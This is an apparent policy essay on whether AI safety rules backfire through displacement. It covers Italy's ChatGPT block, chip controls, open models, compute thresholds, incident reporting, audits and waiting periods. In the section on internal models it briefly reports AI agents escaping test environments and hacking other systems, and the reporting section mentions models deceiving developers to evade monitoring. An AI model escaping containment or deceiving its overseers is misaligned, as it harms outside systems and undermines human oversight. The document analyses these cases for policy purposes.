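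The block began suddenly and affected only one country, which made it a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France. It measured their output using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organization.

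Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output, although Italians resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers that beginners could not recognize, and another is that it distracted them.

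*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal over four months instead of two weeks and reached nearly the opposite result. It found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent, and that less experienced programmers lost the most. The longer period is better for detecting slow effects and less sensitive to one unusual week, such as the week before Easter that the shorter study relied on. But it leaves more time for something unrelated to change in one of the countries. Both studies suggest that the average effect was far smaller than a halving.

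Lower output is a drawback of the block, but not a safety risk. The evidence on displacement comes from attempts to get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Italian searches for VPNs, a common tool for bypassing national blocks, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index on the first working day, and 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of one type of connection to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent, while use of the standard type hardly changed.

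Searches show interest rather than use, and nobody counted how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. People could also legally switch to other chatbots, which the authority had not blocked. The block did not protect people who bypassed it, because they still gave OpenAI their data, but it did push OpenAI to respond to the authority's complaints. There is middle-grade evidence that users offset part of the block's benefit, but the claim that the block left Italians with less privacy is untested.

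### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls are meant to protect national security by limiting the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Critics predict that Chinese companies will smuggle the chips or replace them with Chinese ones, much as American software firms predicted in the 1990s that foreign encryption would replace theirs.

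Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a 2022 chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a common unit of computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports allege were diverted or went missing, and assumed that investigators detect roughly a quarter of all smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Both estimates are rough. Prosecutors have not yet proven most of the allegations in court, and the detection rate is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

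Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any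 customer it believed was diverting them to China. The testimony leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but it does not help measure how much.

Chinese companies have also legally rented restricted chips in data centers outside China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of the controls by the research firm Rhodium Group.

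Even large-scale smuggling does not mean the controls backfired. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million of them legal, and that the world had about 22 million. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have owned 15 percent of the world total, or 3.3 million, without the controls. The controls then kept out 2.1 million and smugglers brought back 0.66 million, so the displaced share, d, is about 0.3. A smuggled chip would have to be more than three times as dangerous as a legal one to cancel the benefit. It may be harder to monitor, but it does the same calculations. Rented chips would raise the displaced share further.

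The controls could still backfire if they led China to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have had. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described China as trying to make nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home while facing the controls. He also said that Chinese laboratories were getting more out of limited computing power by making their models more efficient. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of its effort to make chips at home.

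So far Chinese chips have replaced little of what the controls keep out. A Council on Foreign Relations article projected that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its assumptions favor Huawei because it starts from twice the highest public estimate of the company's 2025 output. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that in 2026 Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States.

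Rhodium Group compared looser and stricter policies up to 2030. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rental through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

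Huang and others argue that strict controls would speed up Chinese chip production. In the worst case for the controls, production would grow quickly only if they were strictly enforced. The American lead in 2030 would then be the same under strict controls with fast growth as under looser controls with slow growth. Strict controls would give the United States a larger lead before 2030 but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they do not cover how either country would use its computing power.

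*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, partly because of the chip controls. Moderate evidence suggests that the controls shifted chip purchases to smuggling and rental. The claim that they made anyone less safe is untested, and the remaining gap in computing power is evidence against it.

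### Attackers and open models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest models with filters that block dangerous requests, and they can close the accounts of people who misuse the models. They cannot do this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Tighter restrictions on one company's models could therefore push attackers toward models that nobody supervises.

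On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new type, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

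This fits displacement, since the attackers used models that no one supervised or accounts that belonged to someone else. But they may have chosen open models for their low price, without ever trying a restricted one. Open models have also improved, so attackers would probably use them more even if no company restricted its models. Resold access is a different problem, because the buyer is using a restricted model and the developer can still close the account. Better evidence would be a jump in attacks using open models just after a major developer tightened its filters, or proof that the same attackers had switched.

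The hazard ratio is also unclear. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who switches to an open model has a weaker tool, but no company can then watch for misuse, cut the attacker off or alert the police.

Restrictions could also do harm if they make models refuse to help defenders, which would add to L, the protection lost because of a rule. A defender's request to analyze malicious software or test a company's own network looks much like an attacker's. Researchers can test how often models refuse such requests, but no published figures appear to link a refusal to an attack that the defender would otherwise have stopped. The claims that restrictions move attackers to open models and that they weaken defenders both get the lowest grade.

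### Models that stay inside the company

If a safety rule applies only when a company releases a model, the company has a reason not to release it. It can still use the model for its own research and programming, where fewer outsiders can notice a problem. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

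The exemption became disputed after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The opposing argument is that an agent that breaks into someone else's computer is acting in the real world, whatever its developer intended. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

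If the exemption does cover these tests, the law has a serious gap. But Anthropic and OpenAI would have tested their models before release even without the Act, so the escapes do not show that the Act caused any risky testing. Showing that would require evidence that a company kept a model internal, or kept it internal for longer, to avoid the Act's requirements.

Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed that their company's strongest internal models could be safely released, so their motive was reportedly fear of the models rather than a wish to escape regulation. Withholding a model because it is dangerous serves the purpose of a safety rule, and it also keeps the model from people who would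 misuse it.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The escapes support this, since they happened during testing. An internal model could be more dangerous than a released one if the company gives it more freedom or watches it less closely, but nobody outside the company has the data to compare the two. The claim that release rules encourage companies to keep risky models internal is plausible but untested.

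### How a weak standard could lower safety

Mathematical models can show how companies might respond to a rule before anyone has data. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a healthcare firm, that adapts the system and brings it to market. Both can spend money to improve performance and safety, and they split the revenue in fixed proportions. The developer moves first and can predict how the specialist will respond. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the finished product, the developer's version, or both.

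A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. The developer adds x units of safety and the specialist adds y. Each unit brings both firms 2 in revenue, and a firm's cost is the square of what it adds. Their profits from safety are then

Developer: 2(x + y) − x²

Specialist: 2(x + y) − y²

Without a rule, each firm adds 1 unit, because any more would cost more than it brought in. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 3.

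Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6, which it already exceeds. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.6 units before it can sell the product. The developer then earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 at no cost, more than the 3 it earned before. So it adds nothing, and the rule lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
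|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 for the product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.4 for the product | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −0.96 |
| 2 for the developer's version, 4 for the product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the product alone backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A higher minimum improves safety, but the specialist loses money on safety and will quit unless it earns enough from performance.

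In the last row, by contrast, the regulator sets high minimums for both firms, safety doubles, and both earn more than they did without a rule. Each firm receives only half the revenue that its own safety work creates, so it does too little on its own. Under the rule, each can count on the other to contribute.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak standards can backfire in this way for a class of cases with quadratic costs. The result holds as long as both firms would invest in safety and performance without a rule, and improving either safety or performance does not make the other much more expensive. Weak minimums for both firms can also backfire, but a minimum for the developer alone cannot.

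Under different assumptions, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum standard increases investment in safety instead of backfiring, whether it applies to the AI provider or to the firms that use its system. In its model, one provider sells access to its AI system to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the system makes a harmful mistake. More safety training makes these mistakes rarer. The provider decides how much training to do, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Afterward, the firms can add their own safety training.

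How the developer gets paid probably explains much of the disagreement. In the first model, the developer keeps the same share of revenue even if it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, a firm that expects to do more safety work gains less from the system and pays less for it, so the provider earns less if it neglects safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to bargaining and competition among the firms, which the earlier model leaves out, and to that model's simpler treatment of costs.

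Tsoy's result offers limited reassurance because it covers only everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophes. The provider may still invest too little in safety, and a strict standard could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Neither model uses data on how companies responded to a real rule, so the backfiring result has the lowest grade of evidence. Researchers could test it by checking whether developers of AI systems spend less on safety after a government sets a weak standard for the companies that adapt those systems.

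### Fear of losing the race

Some writers treat displacement as a normal result of AI regulation. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, asserts that regulation "often displaces rather than eliminates harm" but provides no measurements. Politicians and AI companies make a more specific claim, that strict domestic rules would let a foreign rival take the lead. In the first section's terms, they expect both d and k to be high, because a large share of advanced AI development would move to a country that takes less care.

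The law professor Gilad Abiri thinks this fear is overstated. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a lead lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure.

Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that drops its rules may gain only a brief advantage. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Deregulation also makes a country less secure because it makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier and increases the risk of deploying AI that nobody can control. If every country deregulates because it expects the others to, all of them end up in more danger.

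The argument about short leads is the most persuasive. But if rivals copy new capabilities within months, a country's own safety rules cannot keep dangerous ones out of foreign hands for long. The rules would still reduce accidents and misuse involving that country's own systems.

A short lead could also matter more than Abiri allows. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over what will happen if AI systems become able to build their own successors without human help. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Abiri's argument is much stronger if the effects come gradually.

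The evidence that regulation does not slow innovation comes largely from environmental rules. A review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That makes the most alarming predictions less likely, but the comparison may understate the risk for AI because a team of AI researchers is easier to move than a factory.

Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many supporters of stricter chip controls believe the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. By that reasoning, limiting China's computing power could make US safety rules less likely to shift the lead abroad. Nobody has yet shown that an AI safety rule moved advanced development to another country, or measured how much more dangerous the work became after a move.

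## Tests for AI safety proposals

Governments usually have to choose AI rules before anyone can measure how companies and attackers respond, but they can check a proposal for the weaknesses that caused trouble in other fields.

One existing method for this is risk-risk analysis. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that governments should weigh the risk a rule is meant to reduce (the target risk) against any risks the rule creates (countervailing risks). For example, chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but forms by-products that may cause cancer. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they affect the same people. The table sorts examples from earlier sections this way, including some harms that critics feared but that were not documented.

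| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Someone who misused OxyContin dies of a heroin overdose | A driver feels safer with a seat belt, speeds and kills a pedestrian |
| Different kind of harm | Someone who switches from pills to injecting heroin gets hepatitis C | Rules for anthrax laboratories delay a vaccine that the public later needs |

Since 2003 the White House has told federal agencies, in its guidance on regulatory analysis (Circular A-4), to consider the risks that a rule might itself create or increase. The guidance does not bind state legislatures, which wrote the main American AI safety laws.

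Many of the classic examples in risk-risk analysis are unintended side effects, such as those of chlorine in drinking water, but banks, drug dealers and hackers deliberately look for ways around rules. Paz therefore recommends simulating how companies would respond to an AI rule before it takes effect, then revising the rule as evidence comes in. The seven questions below also focus on deliberate responses, and each includes a sign of failure that could be observed.

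### Seven questions

1. Where will the restricted activity go, and is d·k below 1? The switch from OxyContin to heroin showed why both the displaced share, d, and the hazard ratio, k, matter. A rule is failing if harm from uncovered products rises by at least as much as harm from covered products falls.

2. Does the rule hinder defenders more than attackers? Anthrax researchers published much less per dollar after the select agent rules. A warning sign would be defenders giving up projects or waiting months for permission while attacks continue at the same rate.

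3. Can a firm comply by changing the proxy and not the risk? Banks did this when they moved loans into conduits. The usual sign is a cluster of products just below a threshold.

4. Does honest reporting cost more than silence or noise? Banks flooded investigators with reports because over-reporting was cheaper than missing a case. Regulators should worry if reports multiply but investigators use a shrinking share of them, or if companies report almost nothing while outsiders keep finding incidents.

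5. Will protected parties take more risk at others' expense? State banks did so once their deposits had insurance. The sign would be companies with insurance or a liability shield spending less on safety than similar companies without one.

6. What weak point stays behind if the rule lapses or its access is stolen? Export-grade encryption outlived the law that required it, and hackers obtained records from court-ordered surveillance. Inspectors have found a failure if old access or weakened features still work after the reason for them has gone.

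7. Who measures the result, and when is the rule revised? Nobody appears to have tracked where the virus projects halted in 2014 went. A rule fails here if its review date passes and nobody has published a count of harm that includes the places where activity could have moved.

The answers supply the values for the formula in the first section. Displacement, proxies and extra risk-taking affect d and k, while lost defensive work adds to L. Reporting and review determine whether anyone will learn these values. A bad answer is usually a reason to redesign a rule rather than drop it, because a flawed rule can still do more good than harm.

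### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish basic information about each one they release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

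The amount of computation used in training is a convenient proxy for what a model can do, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a developer can make a model more capable without increasing training computation, by letting the model reason for longer when people use it. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the large model's computation counts toward the small model's total.

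Better training methods also weaken the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Next year, matching a model that just exceeds California's threshold today would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations, too few for SB 53 to apply. After a little more than two years, matching it would take too few operations to reach the European threshold as well.

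The leading companies are unlikely to evade the law by staying below 10^26 operations, because they would lose far more in performance than they would save in paperwork. The gap matters more for the companies behind them, which could eventually match today's most dangerous abilities without any duties under the law. The California legislature acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

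SB 53 already closes some loopholes. It counts computation that a developer uses to modify an earlier model, so splitting the work into stages doesn't lower the total. It also adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the $500 million test by dividing itself into smaller firms. However, a rich laboratory that keeps its models internal may have too little revenue to meet that test. A spending test would cover such a laboratory even if it sold nothing. According to Quartz (2026), a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

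A cluster of models trained with just under 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, would suggest evasion. Outsiders might not see it, because the law's public reports don't have to include the amount of computation used. Legislators could fix this by requiring every developer above a much lower threshold to disclose that amount, without adding other duties.

From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself and apply the rules to individual models below it. Developers of models above it can argue that their models pose no systemic risk.

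### Reporting deadlines

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

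Developers are unlikely to flood regulators with reports as banks did, because both laws define an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

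The greater danger is that companies won't report at all. Many near misses don't count as incidents, so companies may legally keep them to themselves. The deadlines can also discourage companies from investigating. California's 15-day deadline begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't investigate a strange event may never trigger it. New York partly fixes this by also starting the deadline when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Managers therefore can't delay a report by refusing to reach a formal conclusion, but they still have a reason to avoid learning the facts.

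The fines may be too small to change this. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue, and bad publicity could easily cost more. Developers with less revenue also have to report incidents, but neither state can fine them under these laws for failing to do so.

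Supporters of these laws can point to protections for honest reporting. Both states keep incident reports out of public records, which gives developers less reason to avoid filing them. Both also let developers correct a report later, so a short deadline need not force them to guess. California also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

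A safe harbor for reporting near misses would also help. NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports since 1976. The US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize people for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents. An AI version could protect companies that promptly report a contained escape or an attempted theft, while still punishing those that hide incidents. It should protect the act of reporting but still let victims sue over any harm.

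California's and New York's different reporting deadlines will not provide a good natural experiment, because the same large companies have to obey both laws. Researchers could still check whether reports reach California sooner after New York's rule takes effect, but only if California releases the dates. SB 53 requires only an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies, starting in January 2027, and New York's first summary is due a year later.

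### Audits in Illinois

California's SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group thinks enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. By contrast, a law Illinois passed in 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028, to check whether they have complied with its requirements for safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026).

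A framework is largely a company's own description of how it will manage catastrophic risk, so an audit can confirm that the company kept its promises without showing that the promises were adequate. California and New York can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which may encourage developers to promise less. A company that promises a specific test before every release can be fined for skipping it, but one that promises to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to penalize.

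Both states limit that temptation by listing ten topics that every framework must cover, and New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Companies must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Researchers could therefore look for this failure by comparing successive versions and counting the measurable commitments that were removed.

How companies choose auditors also matters. Illinois requires auditors to have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would rate evaluators and use an assignment system to stop companies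 from picking the most lenient one.

In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories often falsely reported pollution just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. This supports assigning auditors to AI developers independently, but assignment alone may achieve less there because AI safety is harder to measure than factory pollution.

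Sharing sensitive files with auditors also gives thieves another place to steal them. Illinois requires developers to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents published with redactions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers may set security and confidentiality conditions. If auditors inspected sensitive files on the developer's own computers, there would be fewer copies to steal.

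### Outside testing and a waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter federal legislation on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of development. Government agencies or organizations they license would test advanced models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

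Testing what a model can do measures the hazard more directly than counting training operations, but the science of testing is immature. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports mandatory testing and thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects unavoidable disputes over which ones to block.

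Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees could notice problems that a formal test would miss, but more people would then be able to leak or steal a model. Background checks alone might not prevent a leak or theft, as the anthrax letters suggested. AI companies could reduce the risk by recording what evaluators open and preventing any one person from copying a model's weights.

During the waiting period, research would mostly use the company's previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because the previous model is only slightly behind. They estimate that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would postpone it by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90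 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He uses the same group's modeling, so the estimates are not independent, and he describes his as highly uncertain.

This displacement makes the rule weaker but not harmful. The previous model is less capable and testers have had longer to study it, so k is probably below 1. Displacement to foreign developers could be more serious. One recent news report considered a nine-month lead over Chinese models possible. If so, the four-month wait would use up about half of that lead, leaving less time for other precautions.

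Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei welcomes a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents between the two countries. The hotline would not limit development, but it could help each government learn whether the other is having similar problems.

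The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" creates another loophole, because a company could improve its model in many small steps, none of which is significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a design that would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed the waiting period, so that small steps add up. The waiting period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights. Someone who stole the hash could not use it to reconstruct the model.

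The same proposal would let developers keep training during the wait. Blocking training too would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The proposal would bar developers from using a new version internally for anything except safety testing, which could hurt defenders. An auditor could therefore approve early use of a named version to respond to a specific emergency, such as an attack by another AI system. This exception matters less in Amodei's version, which restricts only work on making future models more capable, so a company could immediately use its new model to find and fix software flaws.

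Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. An expiry date would balance that power by making legislators decide again after they have seen evidence. But companies may put off expensive compliance if they expect a rule to lapse.

### A break-even estimate for open-weight limits

None of the American laws described here bans open-weight models. Under SB 53, offering a model for download counts as deployment, so the developer may do it after publishing a report. Supporters of a ban on the most dangerous models argue that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Opponents reply that attackers would download a foreign model instead.

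The formula can show how much switching would make a ban backfire. Suppose a country bans the release of open-weight models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The following assumptions are invented:

- Without the ban, attackers using these models would cause 1,000 units of harm a year (N·h).
- An attacker who switches to a foreign open model causes 90 percent as much harm, because that model is slightly weaker (k = 0.9).
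- Defenders lose tools that would have prevented 250 units of harm (L), after allowing for any substitutes they find.

The change in harm is then

ΔH = 1,000 × (0.9·d − 1) + 250

This equals zero when d = 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83, so the ban backfires if more than about 83 percent of the attackers' activity moves to foreign models. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | k | L | Break-even d | Change in harm if d is 90 percent |
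|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 250 | 83% | +60 |
| Foreign models catch up | 1.0 | 250 | 75% | +150 |
| Vetted defenders keep access | 0.9 | 50 | None | −140 |
| Other countries adopt the same limit | 0.5 | 250 | None | −300 |

"None" means the ban would reduce harm even if every attacker switched. In this example, giving vetted defenders access turns a small increase in harm into a clear reduction, even though attackers can switch just as easily.

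The displaced share could be very high. Downloading a model is free and quick, whereas someone who lost a legal supply of opioids had to find a dealer. A ban by one country would do little if foreign developers offered equally good models, but an agreement among the main AI-producing countries would do much more.

Vetted access has weaknesses. If a defender receives a copy of the weights and someone leaks it, the ban has failed. Access through a monitored online service avoids this but does not suit a hospital that can't send patient data outside. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may lack the time to apply, just as small laboratories struggled with the paperwork for controlled microbes. A simple application with a guaranteed response time would keep L lower.

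Researchers could replace the invented numbers by asking security teams which tasks they do with open models and whether other tools could do the same tasks. They could also study what attackers did after a popular model became unavailable. The calculation covers only cyberattacks, so a full assessment would also count the benefits of open models for research, privacy and competition.

### Liability and insurance

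Some proposals for AI rules would protect companies from lawsuits if they comply. That resembles deposit insurance without bank supervision, because the company keeps the profit from a risky decision while other people bear more of the loss. Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. Legislators who want to reward compliance could instead offer faster approvals, which would leave victims' right to sue unchanged.

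Insurance against AI disasters could also encourage carelessness, but the insurer would have a reason to prevent it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces total harm when the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the extra risk-taking that coverage encourages. An insurer can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse coverage and make the company pay part of any loss. American deposit insurance in the 1910s included few of these safeguards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the subject.

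Trout thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for everyday failures. A company without enough money to pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, since its losses stop at bankruptcy. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. Each would then have a reason to watch the others. He would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it wholly owns, because the developer would in effect still bear the risk.

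The main difficulty with insurance is pricing events that have never happened. If the premium is too low, or the same for everyone, the insurance will encourage the behavior it was supposed to prevent. Regulators could check for this by comparing the premiums that careful and careless developers pay.

### The same questions without a rule

The same questions should apply to having no rule, which is also a policy. Without common requirements, customers and investors may move to whichever developer releases products fastest, even if it takes the least care. A company can drop a voluntary safety commitment when it becomes expensive, or keep an incident secret while a more honest competitor suffers bad publicity. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting by some developers was too inconsistent to protect the public.

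Voluntary action can still help. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company attracts employees with good safety practices and competitors copy them to avoid losing recruits. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also encourages competitors to race toward superintelligence, and that its best practices are still inadequate. Recruitment gives companies little reason to adopt precautions that job candidates can't see.

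A rule can still reduce risk compared with having no rule, even if displacement removes part of its benefit. The remaining benefit may not justify the burden the rule imposes, however, and a less burdensome rule might achieve as much.

A federal law could create a gap if it preempts, or cancels, state rules before its own protections are ready. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's June framework would accept preemption only if federal requirements were at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures, and only for the specific subjects they cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's competing proposal for describing preemption in far more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess models. One fix would be to keep state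 laws in force until federal evaluators have published their first results.
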